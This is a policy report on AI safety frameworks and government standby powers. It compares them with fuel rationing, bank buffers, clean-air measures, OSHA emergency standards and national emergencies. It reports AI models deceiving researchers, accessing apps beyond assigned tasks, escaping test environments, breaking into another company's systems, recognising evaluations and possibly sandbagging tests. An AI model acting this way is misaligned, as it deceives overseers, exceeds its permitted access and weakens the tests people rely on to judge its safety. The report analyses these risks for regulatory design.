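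OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company describes the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). An incident, rather than a measured capability, again prompted it.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision was based on the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Earlier that month, Lehane had written that Astra models must pass an alignment evaluation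 before wider use inside the company, but he did not give a pass mark.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, despite rating it Critical for hacking, the best-known written threshold. It could do so because its framework allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI held back Astra's successor under an unpublished standard.

### Tests that cannot rule a capability out

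Karnofsky's 2024 paper describes an ideal experiment that nobody could safely run, in which researchers compare how well novices build a weapon with and without a model's help. Substituting harmless germs makes the experiment possible, but it is still slow and expensive. Companies therefore mostly used quick tests that were easier than the real task. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't guide somebody through making a virus, but one that answers them well may still be unable to help with the laboratory work.

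By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that it was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more capable models were already available by the time such studies finished.

These trials are often inconclusive because they include too few people. Suppose 2 percent of novices can complete a task without AI and 4 percent can with it. Most people would worry about a model that doubled the number of successful attackers. But in a trial with 50 people in each group, the expected result is one success without AI and two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical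 significance.

Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to expect models to visibly cross a single threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 safeguards even when it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the company activated them because it was able to implement them. Anthropic changed this rule when following it might have required a pause.

### Models that recognize a test

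Tests of behavior are also becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96 percent of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and never see it sabotage its work. If all the runs were typical of ordinary use, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of sabotage was below about 0.3 percent. But if the model identified 960 of the runs as possible tests and would never misbehave in those, only the other 40 would be informative, and the testers could conclude with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 7 percent.

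A model that considers whether it is being tested may not change its behavior, and OpenAI's tests still caught deception by GPT-6.1 Astra. A failed test is therefore still strong evidence of a problem, but a passed test is now weaker evidence of safety. A legal trigger that depends on observed misbehavior could miss more dangerous models as models get better at recognizing tests.

A related weakness of capability tests is that a model could deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning it to do well on the task can help, but testers may not know whether this has worked. In its current policy, Anthropic expects to keep showing that its models will not commit sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

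### Each company has its own plan

The companies' frameworks also make it hard for others to prepare. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies contain clear internal triggers but reveal too little about how a company would act on a warning. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework named dangerous capabilities but left the safeguards for each to be decided later, so an outsider who learned that a model had crossed a threshold could not have known what the company would do next.

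Companies can also respond differently to similar warnings. By mid-August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The incidents differed in scale, so both decisions may have been reasonable, but no one could have predicted either decision from the companies' published thresholds.

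Mengesha also points out that some warnings don't fit any company's categories. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers but be unable to improve itself. The developer, the cloud company that owns the computers and the government would all have to respond, possibly without having discussed the problem before. Mengesha proposes a registry in which each of them would file a plan stating when it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might have to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

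The registry would not require companies to agree on how likely a disaster is, so people with different timelines could support it. Companies would probably resist because a published plan limits their freedom to change course. Keeping the plans confidential, as Mengesha allows, might reduce that resistance, but then the public could not see whether a company had done what it promised.

### What a law could take over

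Legislators could copy the burden of proof from Anthropic's 2025 policy, but only for safeguards that companies can afford. For example, developers could be required to block dangerous answers unless they showed that their model was well below a threshold. If the same presumption applied to a ban on training, it could stop almost every advanced model, because nobody can prove that the dangerous capability is absent. But if a ban required proof of danger, that proof may not arrive until after the next model.

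In both companies, executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If admitting a problem would delay a product worth $2 billion, they have a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive. A law could give the decision to an outside body. It could also start with milder consequences, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does, so that companies have less to fear from an honest result.

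Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed a threshold, according to the policy's changelog. The July revision concerned automated AI research. Suppose AI progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 4, but AI tools kept it at 10. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold because the overall rate had not increased, even though progress was two and a half times as fast as it would have been without the tools. Kokotajlo might see the tools' contribution as the warning he was looking for.

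Some critics think such changes let companies avoid acting on their own warnings. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people writing conditions in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals, and that such behavior has now occurred. But early conditions can be badly chosen. In 2024, Anthropic removed one on models' ability to copy themselves and adapt, after deciding that the level it had set did not justify ASL-3. A law could allow revisions but require an agency to publish its reasons and take comments before loosening a threshold.

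Legislators would also have to decide which document counts as a company's framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, and Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework may therefore not cover promises made only in the companies' voluntary policies. A statute that set its own threshold would avoid this problem.

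Lehane has asked governments for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A federal threshold would bind all American developers, so a careful company would not fall behind a careless domestic rival by obeying it. It could still fall behind a foreign one, and companies would probably ask for an escape clause like Anthropic's. If developers could invoke the clause themselves, the law would be little firmer than the voluntary promises. If an official had to decide whether a foreign competitor was close enough to justify it, that official would face the pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic.

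## Standby powers in other fields: fuel rationing, bank capital, air quality, workplace safety and emergencies

Government powers over fuel, banks, air pollution, workplaces and national emergencies have for decades depended on findings similar to the one an official would have to make to invoke an escape clause in an AI law.

### What counts as a standby authority

Officials can use a standby authority only after a trigger or a finding. Unlike a finding in everyday enforcement, this finding concerns general conditions and activates rules that previously applied to nobody. For example, a health inspector uses an everyday power to close a dirty restaurant, but a health commissioner would hold a standby authority if the city council let the commissioner close every restaurant after declaring an epidemic.

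Some standby laws keep a finished rule in reserve, while others give officials only a rough plan or permission to write a rule quickly. A plan with no legal power behind it is not a standby law, because officials would have to ask the legislature for the power during the crisis. But legal power is of little use without a plan. In GAO's *The Effects of the Fiscal Year 1983 Budget* (1982), Congress's auditors welcomed a bill to give the President emergency powers over oil, but warned that "emergency preparedness is more than legal authority". They thought a contingency measure would work only if officials had fully developed and tested it, kept it ready and could put it into effect quickly.

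### Gasoline rationing

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which required the President to write a gasoline rationing plan and submit it for approval. The plan was due by June 1976, according to GAO. President Carter sent it to Congress on 1 March 1979, during the oil shortage that followed the Iranian revolution.

Carter's standby gasoline rationing plan would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it within 60 days. The Senate approved it by 58 votes to 39, and Carter urged the House to follow, calling it "simply a standby measure" (Carter, *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan*, 1979). Speaker Thomas O'Neill told members that "this is the only plan you have". The House rejected it by 246 to 159 (The Michigan Daily, *House rejects Carter's gas rationing plan*, 1979).

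Congress then argued for six months over the terms for accepting a new plan. In July the House voted 232 to 187 for a Republican amendment that would have given Congress two chances to reject rationing, once when the President drafted a plan and again when he tried to use it (The Michigan Daily's *Rationing bill collapses in House*). The House also rejected Representative Richard Ottinger's amendment to let the President ration gasoline after a 15 percent shortage lasting 30 days. Ottinger wanted this trigger because a 20 percent threshold would mean waiting until "a truly catastrophic situation prevailed", according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Gasoline Rationing* (1979).

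The Emergency Energy Conservation Act, which became law in November 1979, kept the 20 percent threshold but made a plan much easier to approve. Earlier that year, either house could block a plan by not acting on it. Under the new law, a plan would take effect after 30 days unless both houses passed a resolution against it and the President signed the resolution or Congress overrode his veto.

The Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980) sets out the trigger for rationing. The President had to find that the country faced, or was likely to face, a shortfall of 20 percent in gasoline and similar fuels, compared with projected normal demand, for at least 30 days. He also had to find that other emergency powers could not manage the shortage, that it would probably persist and that it would do major harm to health, safety or the economy. Alternatively, he could impose rationing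 to meet the country's obligations under an international oil-sharing agreement.

The crisis that prompted the 1979 law fell far short of this threshold. Iran had supplied 4 to 5 percent of American oil, so losing all of it would have caused only about a quarter of the required shortfall. It would not have met Ottinger's lower threshold either. Yet oil prices doubled in 1979 and 1980, and GAO auditors later blamed much of that damage on poor planning for a small shortfall.

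Carter submitted the new plan on 12 June 1980. On 30 July its opponents tried to force resolutions of disapproval out of committee, but lost by 60 to 31 in the Senate and 209 to 205 in the House (House vote from Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 1071* (1980)). Senator Charles Percy called the plan "an elaborate and expensive paper mache defense against a very real threat", while Senator Bennett Johnston thought the country needed a way to share out gasoline "should the crunch come" (The Michigan Daily's *Standby gas plan survives challenge* (1980)). They disagreed about whether the plan would help, not about whether a shortage could happen.

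Supporters also could not keep the plan's costs vague, because anyone could work out who would gain from it. The government would issue coupons for each registered vehicle, and people could sell the ones they did not need. By the government's estimate, households with incomes below $5,000 would gain an average of $163 a year, while those earning between $25,000 and $30,000 would lose $158. The second plan also gave priority to more groups than the first, including farmers, taxi firms and newspaper distributors, which may have won votes but made the system harder to run.

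### What was ready when the plan took effect

When the plan gained legal force, the government was not yet able to ration gasoline. The Department of Energy's *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (1980) estimated that preparation would take at least 12 months and cost $103 million, of which the department had so far spent $195,000. Keeping the system ready would then cost $25 million to $39 million a year, and starting it would take another 90 days. Ten years of readiness, including the initial preparation, would have cost $353 million to $493 million, comparable to the $474 million needed to run rationing for three months.

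The department also expected serious mistakes in the first three months, when up to 10 million motorists might receive coupons they were not entitled to and up to 15 million people might not receive coupons they were owed.

The rationing power expired before anyone could have used it. Congress had tied it to an older oil law, as the notes in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) explain, and that law's powers lapsed on 30 September 1981. Even if preparation had started the night the plan survived its last vote and had taken exactly a year, coupons could not have been in use until late October 1981.

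By then rationing had also lost much of its purpose, because President Reagan had lifted the remaining federal controls on oil prices in January 1981. The Energy Department had already pointed out that rationing makes sense only if gasoline is scarce at the going price. If sellers could raise prices until demand fell to match supply, a 20 percent loss of oil might still meet the legal trigger, but drivers would face high prices rather than shortages, and the coupons would be worthless.

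The new administration preferred to rely on the market and abandoned planning for mandatory limits on demand. GAO thought this went too far, although its report *The United States Remains Unprepared For Oil Import Disruptions* (1981) called rationing "clumsy and expensive." The report recommended studying an emergency oil tax whose proceeds would go back to the public. In March 1982, Reagan vetoed a bill that would have given presidents new standby powers over oil. Congress repealed what was left of the 1975 act's standby energy provisions in November 2000.

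About 4.8 billion ration coupons left over from the 1970s ended up in huts at an Army depot in Pueblo, Colorado. Reason's *Coupon Caper* reported that the coupons had deteriorated too much to use.

Carter did use one power from the same 1975 act. In 1979 he submitted three conservation plans, and Congress approved only the one limiting temperatures in commercial buildings. The limits applied nationwide from July 1979 until Reagan revoked them in February 1981, and may have saved about 160,000 barrels of oil a day. Unlike rationing, they needed no coupons, new bank accounts or local boards, and it was much less obvious who would lose from them.

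### The countercyclical capital buffer for banks

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders stand to lose before its depositors do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, created the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks must build up this extra capital when lending is booming, so that when a crisis arrives regulators need only announce that banks may use it.

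The Basel Committee's guide for setting the buffer starts with the credit gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to annual output and the long-run trend in that ratio. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide suggests a buffer of zero. The suggested buffer then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily) when the gap reaches 10 points. For gaps in between, the formula is:

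buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

If debt is 160 percent of output and the trend is 154 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to hold an extra £2.5 billion of capital.

The formula is only a guide, and national regulators can depart from it, partly because it can fail in a recession. Suppose output in the example falls by 10 percent while debts stay the same. The ratio rises to about 178 percent, and if the trend hardly moves, the gap widens to almost 24 points. The formula would then set the buffer at its maximum just when banks most need to use it.

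Britain used this discretion to build a buffer that the formula did not require, and so had one to release when the pandemic came. Its credit gap was negative in the late 2010s, because debt had been growing slowly since the crisis, so the formula pointed to zero. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee nevertheless set the buffer at 1 percent and planned to raise it to 2 percent in December 2020. On 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the committee cut the rate to zero with immediate effect so that banks could keep lending (Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2020)).

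The Bank of England committee also said it expected to hold the rate at zero for at least 12 months. Banks get a year's notice of an increase, so none would take effect before March 2022. A bank could therefore lend the money without worrying that it would soon have to raise new capital. The rate returned to 1 percent in December 2022 and reached 2 percent in July 2023.

The Federal Reserve has the same kind of power over the largest American banks and has always kept the buffer at zero. In March 2019 its board voted four to one to leave it there. Lael Brainard, who dissented, wanted banks to build up capital while profits were strong. Other board members argued that the largest banks already had enough capital because the permanent requirements were high. When the pandemic arrived a year later, the Federal Reserve had no such buffer to release and relaxed other rules instead.

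The board may have been right that American banks were safe enough without the buffer, but that is a reason to abolish the power or build it into the permanent rules. The power to release the buffer is useful only if regulators have first been willing to require it in good years.

### Contingency measures under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act requires a state to write a plan for any area whose air fails a national standard. Since 1990, the plan has had to include contingency measures, which are extra pollution limits that start if the area misses its deadline or falls behind on the way. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determines that the area has missed its target, these measures must take effect without further action by the state or the EPA, so nobody has to decide at that point whether a response is worthwhile.

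The state drafts the reserve measures and puts them through the usual hearings beforehand. For ozone, the EPA long treated a year's worth of progress, about 3 percent of an area's baseline emissions, as the normal size of the cuts to hold in reserve. An area that started with 200 tons of pollution a day would need about 6 tons a day of cuts in reserve. The measures might tighten limits on solvents in paint or on leaks from oil wells. They have no automatic end date, and a state generally needs EPA approval of a revised plan to drop one.

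For years, the EPA let states meet the requirement by counting measures already in force that cut more pollution than the plan needed. When an area relying on these measures missed its target, no new measures took effect. In *Bahr v. EPA* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a contingency measure must be something the state will do after the failure, and another appeals court extended that reading to the whole country in 2021. The same year, judges rejected the EPA's approval of a measure for California's San Joaquin Valley that would have delivered only a small part of a year's progress.

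States had a reason to avoid the requirement. The Act also requires them to put every reasonably available measure into their main plans, so what remains for the reserve is usually expensive or too small to matter. In 2023 the EPA proposed letting states hold less in reserve if they could show that nothing more was feasible. That may be a sensible response to a shortage of options, but the areas with the worst air, which have already tried most measures, could end up with the weakest automatic response.

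The Act also has a standby power to relax pollution limits. In an energy emergency a governor could suspend parts of the state's plan for up to four months, so that power plants could burn dirtier oil. GAO's auditors found in 1981 that each waiver would save only about 250 barrels a day and would require slow and burdensome procedures.

### Emergency standards for workplaces

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) usually takes years to write a rule because it must publish a proposal and consider comments. Since 1970 it has also had the power to issue an emergency temporary standard, which binds employers as soon as it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. To issue one, according to the Congressional Research Service, OSHA must determine that workers face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or from new hazards, and that the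 emergency standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA then has six months to replace the emergency standard with a permanent one.

OSHA has no rule ready in advance, so it has to write the standard during the emergency and defend it in court almost immediately. Before the pandemic it had issued nine emergency standards. By the Supreme Court's count, courts heard challenges to six of them and fully upheld only one.

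The last of the nine was a 1983 standard on asbestos. OSHA wanted to cut the legal limit from 2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air to 0.5, and estimated that this would save about 80 lives in six months. An appeals court blocked the standard, finding the estimate too uncertain and suggesting that OSHA could achieve much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules. Everyone agreed that asbestos killed people, but OSHA had to prove that it would kill enough of them in the next six months to justify skipping the usual procedure. OSHA finished a permanent rule in 1986 that set an even lower limit of 0.2 fibers.

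OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until June 2021, when it set rules on COVID-19 for health care employers. On 5 November it told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or regular testing. The rule covered about 84 million people, and OSHA expected it to save more than 6,500 lives in six months. An appeals court suspended the rule the next day. The judges later noted that the pandemic was nearly two years old and that OSHA had taken almost two months to write the rule. Another appeals court let it proceed in December.

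On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccination and testing rule by six votes to three (Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022)). The majority reasoned that Congress had authorized OSHA to regulate dangers at work, not public health in general, and that people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. The dissenting justices replied that the virus was plainly a new hazard and spread easily in workplaces. OSHA withdrew the rule on 26 January, 82 days after publishing it, according to ASSP's *OSHA Issues Emergency Temporary Standard on Vaccination and Testing* (2021). It never enforced the testing requirement.

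The majority objected to the size of OSHA's response to COVID-19, because a statute about workplace hazards did not clearly authorize a rule for 84 million people. It did not deny that the disease was a grave danger. A standby law can therefore fail in court even when its trigger has been met, if legislators described the danger carefully but said little about how far officials may go.

### The National Emergencies Act

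By the early 1970s, the United States had four national emergencies in force, the oldest declared by President Roosevelt during the 1933 banking crisis. A Senate committee counted 470 laws that gave the President extra powers during an emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to end this state of permanent emergency.

The Act does not define an emergency. The President decides whether one exists, announces it publicly and names the laws whose powers he intends to use. The declaration gives him access to powers that Congress placed in various other statutes, but it does not itself bring any prepared rule or plan into force. A declaration ends after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, but the President can renew it as many times as he likes by issuing a short notice.

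Carter declared the first emergency under the Act on 14 November 1979, to freeze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Presidents have renewed it every year since, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the latest renewal as 5 November 2025. When that list appeared in June 2026, the emergency that President Bush declared three days after the September 2001 attacks was also still in force.

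Presidents renew these emergencies partly to keep sanctions in force. A separate law from 1977 lets the President block property and trade during a declared emergency, so most declarations serve as the legal basis for sanctions. A president who let the Iranian emergency lapse could lose the power to keep the assets frozen. The President is therefore deciding each year whether to keep the sanctions, and it hardly matters whether anything unexpected is still happening.

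The default ending has also been unreliable when nobody was paying attention. Carter declared another emergency over Iran in April 1980. He lifted its prohibitions in January 1981 but left the emergency in effect, and the Brennan Center found no sign that any president had renewed or ended it. In 2018 an emergency concerning Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months because the White House had dated the previous renewal too early.

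Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive without presenting its decision to the President, so Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Both houses voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed.

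With so few obstacles, the number of declarations depends largely on the President. From 1981 until January 2025, presidents averaged about seven per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis published by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists nine between 20 January and 30 July 2025, and Trump used several of them to impose new tariffs. In February 2026 he issued an order ending certain tariff actions, but in March he renewed the emergency over the trade deficit for another year.

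### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger can force reluctant officials to act, but it may measure the wrong thing, and discretion lets officials correct for that. In banking, the automatic formula would have left Britain without a capital buffer in 2020, while American regulators used their discretion and left the United States without one. Britain had a buffer because its committee treated one as normal in ordinary years, so its members did not need to agree that a crisis was coming before they prepared for it.

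The Clean Air Act makes a response automatic, but state officials still decide what it will be. A state that dislikes the automatic measure can write a weak one years in advance, when few people are watching. An automatic law therefore needs a minimum standard for the measures it triggers, and somebody other than the state to check that they meet it.

What happens when nobody acts also differs from one law to another:

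| Power | What starts it | Record | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline rationing | The President finds a 20 percent shortage | Never used | The authority expires |
| Bank buffer, Britain | A committee votes | Cut to zero in March 2020 | The rate stays where it is |
| Bank buffer, United States | The Federal Reserve votes | Never above zero | The rate stays at zero |
| Clean air measures | The EPA finds a missed target | Often weak or already in force | The measures continue |
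| Emergency workplace standard | OSHA finds grave danger | Eleven issued, five of the first nine blocked at least in part | The standard should end after six months |
| National emergency | The President declares one | At least 89 declarations | The emergency lapses after a year |

A time limit restrains officials only if renewal takes real effort or needs somebody else's consent. OSHA's emergency standards and national emergencies both have short default limits, but their histories are very different. OSHA can extend a standard only by writing a permanent rule, supported by evidence that opponents can attack in court, whereas a president can extend a national emergency by publishing a notice.

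### Powers that go unused

A standby power that nobody uses has still done its job if it would have worked when needed. Gasoline rationing fails this test because the government never built the system. The American bank buffer fails it too, because it never held any capital to release.

People tend to lose interest in a standby power once they have won the fight to create it. Congress argued over rationing for more than a year, and the plan then needed $103 million and a staff to run it. GAO reported that the Energy Department's emergency planning staff fell from 129 in 1981 to a proposed 72 in 1983. It had warned that the best time to prepare was while oil was plentiful, but that was also when an administration could most easily cut the budget. A legislature can reduce this risk by funding preparation in the law that creates the power, or by choosing a measure that needs little upkeep, such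 as a thermostat limit.

### Where the argument moves

These laws changed when people disagreed and what they disagreed about, but none ended the disagreement that led legislators to write it. In 1979, members of Congress who disagreed about the chances of another oil crisis could have accepted a rationing plan that would take effect only if one came. Many of them instead fought over how bad the crisis would have to be, which drivers would get coupons and how many chances Congress would have to block the plan. Opponents of a standby power have good reason to fight while it is being written, because it may be much harder to stop once a crisis has begun.

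Standby powers that were easy to create were contested later. OSHA's emergency power has been law since 1970, and opponents have challenged it mostly when the agency used it. The National Emergencies Act left almost every question to the President, so people argue about each declaration, usually after it has taken effect. A legislature that leaves the trigger vague to win votes is mostly choosing to let courts and officials decide under pressure when the power applies.

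The delay can still be useful. A bank regulator who has already published a buffer rate, the reasons for it and the conditions for releasing it has less to argue about in a crisis than one who has to devise the policy that week. The 1980 rationing plan was never finished, but it would have narrowed the debate in the same way.

### A checklist for any standby power

1. **Would the trigger have caught the crisis that prompted the law?** If not, legislators should explain which crisis they are preparing for.
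2. **Could the measurement go wrong in a crisis?** Legislators should work through the numbers for a bad year, as well as a normal one, and check whether the trigger depends on some other policy that may change.
3. **Who makes the finding, and how often must they consider it?** An official with a regular schedule has to give a reason for doing nothing.
4. **What may officials do once the trigger is met?** The law should describe the largest response it allows, and who would have to obey it.
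5. **Is the response ready, and is it really in reserve?** A measure already in force adds nothing when the trigger is met.
6. **How long would it take to start?** Preparation and legal steps have to fit within the warning the trigger gives, and the authority has to last longer than the preparation.
7. **Who pays to keep it ready, and who tests it?** A power that depends on yearly funding is most vulnerable when the danger seems remote.
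8. **Who has to act for the power to continue?** Renewal by the official who holds the power is a weak limit.
9. **Who can stop its misuse?** The check should not depend on the consent of the person it restrains, and it should work before most of the harm is done.
10. **At what stage can opponents block it?** If they can do so at several stages, supporters should not count on the power being available in a crisis.

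## Proposed standby powers over AI in California, Washington and Brussels

Congress and the state legislatures have not yet expressly authorized any official to order an AI company to switch off a dangerous model. In the autumn of 2026 Governor Newsom's administration and several members of Congress proposed such powers, while the White House relied on agreements with the companies. The European Commission has been able to take a model off the EU market since August. Some of these powers would stay unused until an official made a finding, as gasoline rationing did. Others would apply from a set date, whether or not AI had become more dangerous.

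### What California has enacted and what it has only recommended

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters, he asked how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on their frameworks, a "kill switch", and reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents". A governor can give orders to state agencies, but imposing duties like these on companies requires legislation. The kill switch resembled the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

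The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute. According to the Governor of California's summary, the recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, two powers that no American government has.

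Neither power has been enacted. Under existing statutes, California can collect documents and incident reports, fine a large developer for breaking SB 53, and certify auditors, though companies don't have to hire them. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, as he has in the OpenAI lawsuit, but a judge has to grant it.

Newsom leaves office on 4 January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any bill based on the recommendations. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, after the year in which Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated. A bill passed in a special session, which Newsom had suggested calling, could take effect sooner, on the 91st day after the session ends. A two-thirds vote in each house can make an urgent bill effective immediately.

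### The shutdown power

The Governor's summary does not specify what counts as an emergency or which official would decide. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes both the Californian and federal proposals of November for this. It argues that a legislature can authorize a shutdown in one sentence, but people also need to know what evidence justifies it, who may order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

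California's recommendations are strongest on preparation. Companies would have to write protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and someone would have to verify those protocols. That avoids the main failure of gasoline rationing, where the government had legal power but no working system. It also puts most of the cost on companies that already need a way to stop their own models.

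The scope of an order matters as much as its trigger. Suppose an experimental model escapes from its test environment at a company whose public model handles records for 2,000 hospitals. An order to stop the experiment would do society little harm, but one covering all of the company's models could disrupt the hospitals without making anyone safer. A statute could set out a series of steps, such as cutting off internet access, stopping the test, halting training and only then withdrawing the public service. It could also require officials to explain why a milder step would not work.

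No order could recall a model whose weights are already public. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled.

An emergency order also needs a time limit. If it lasted until officials withdrew it, a company that had fixed the problem might stay shut down because officials feared blame for lifting the order too early. If it lapsed after 14 days unless officials made a new finding and defended it before a judge, renewal would require evidence, as it does for OSHA's emergency standards, and not just a notice.

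### Capping recursive self-improvement

The summary describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". Under a literal reading, a company could escape the cap by keeping one person involved. Suppose AI agents propose 200 experiments a day and an engineer approves each one. In an eight-hour day, the engineer has 2.4 minutes per experiment, enough to approve it but not to understand what the agents are doing.

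The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, addresses the same problem in more precise language. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, quote a clause that would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The center could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

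An input limit might cap the number of chips that AI agents can use for their own experiments. Officials could check compliance fairly easily, but the cap would not stop the feedback loop that Kokotajlo fears, which needs no extra chips. Erdil doubts that the loop is that strong, so he might consider an input limit sufficient.

A limit on the growth of capabilities addresses the loop directly but is harder to enforce. Suppose officials let a developer double its effective compute every six months, and its AI systems then found a training method four times as efficient. The developer would have to train its next model on half as many chips as before. It would have a strong incentive to understate the improvement, and officials would need access to its research records to detect this.

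Neither limit would necessarily apply in the case Anthropic considered in July, where AI tools only kept progress from slowing, because the overall pace would look normal. A rule on human oversight might apply, since people would be doing much less of the work.

### Emergency halt orders in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous models. They are the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy; the MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff; and the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change.

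Some of the powers in these bills are for emergencies. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. The bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, and Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after that draft, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test, and a Republican cosponsor, Erin Houchin, said in a press release from Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

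The SAFE sponsors describe their trigger more broadly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors published this outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December.

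The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into another company's systems, was plausibly a serious and immediate danger. It is much less likely to count as an imminent catastrophic risk if Congress gives "catastrophic" a meaning close to the one in SB 53. The broader wording would therefore have let the Secretary act in the case that prompted much of this legislation.

A halt power would not have stopped the attack, which OpenAI says it learned of only afterward, but an order could have stopped similar tests until investigators understood what had gone wrong. OpenAI later chose to pause some of its training, and the power would matter most at a company that refused to do the same.

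A member of the President's cabinet would make the finding. President Trump has called the industry's calls for a slowdown a "conspiracy", so his administration might not use the power even if the evidence were strong. Another administration might use it against a company it disliked. Winter and Bullock saw that danger in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic.

The Secretary's technical evidence would probably come from the testing center, which the government now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the center's experts found a model dangerous and the White House disagreed, the public might never hear of the finding. Legislators could require the center to send its findings to Congress when it sends them to the Secretary.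 The Secretary could still refuse to act, but would have to explain why.

### Rules that would apply to every release

Most of the SAFE Act would apply to every covered model. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

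MONITOR would create a licensing system by requiring approval before each release. It relies on independent verification organizations for testing, whereas SAFE would have the government test models directly. FRONTIER also uses independent organizations but would impose no binding federal safety standards. According to Policy Gradients, its July version required large developers to have an outsider certify that they complied with a framework of their choice, and only the very largest had to have a licensed organization judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

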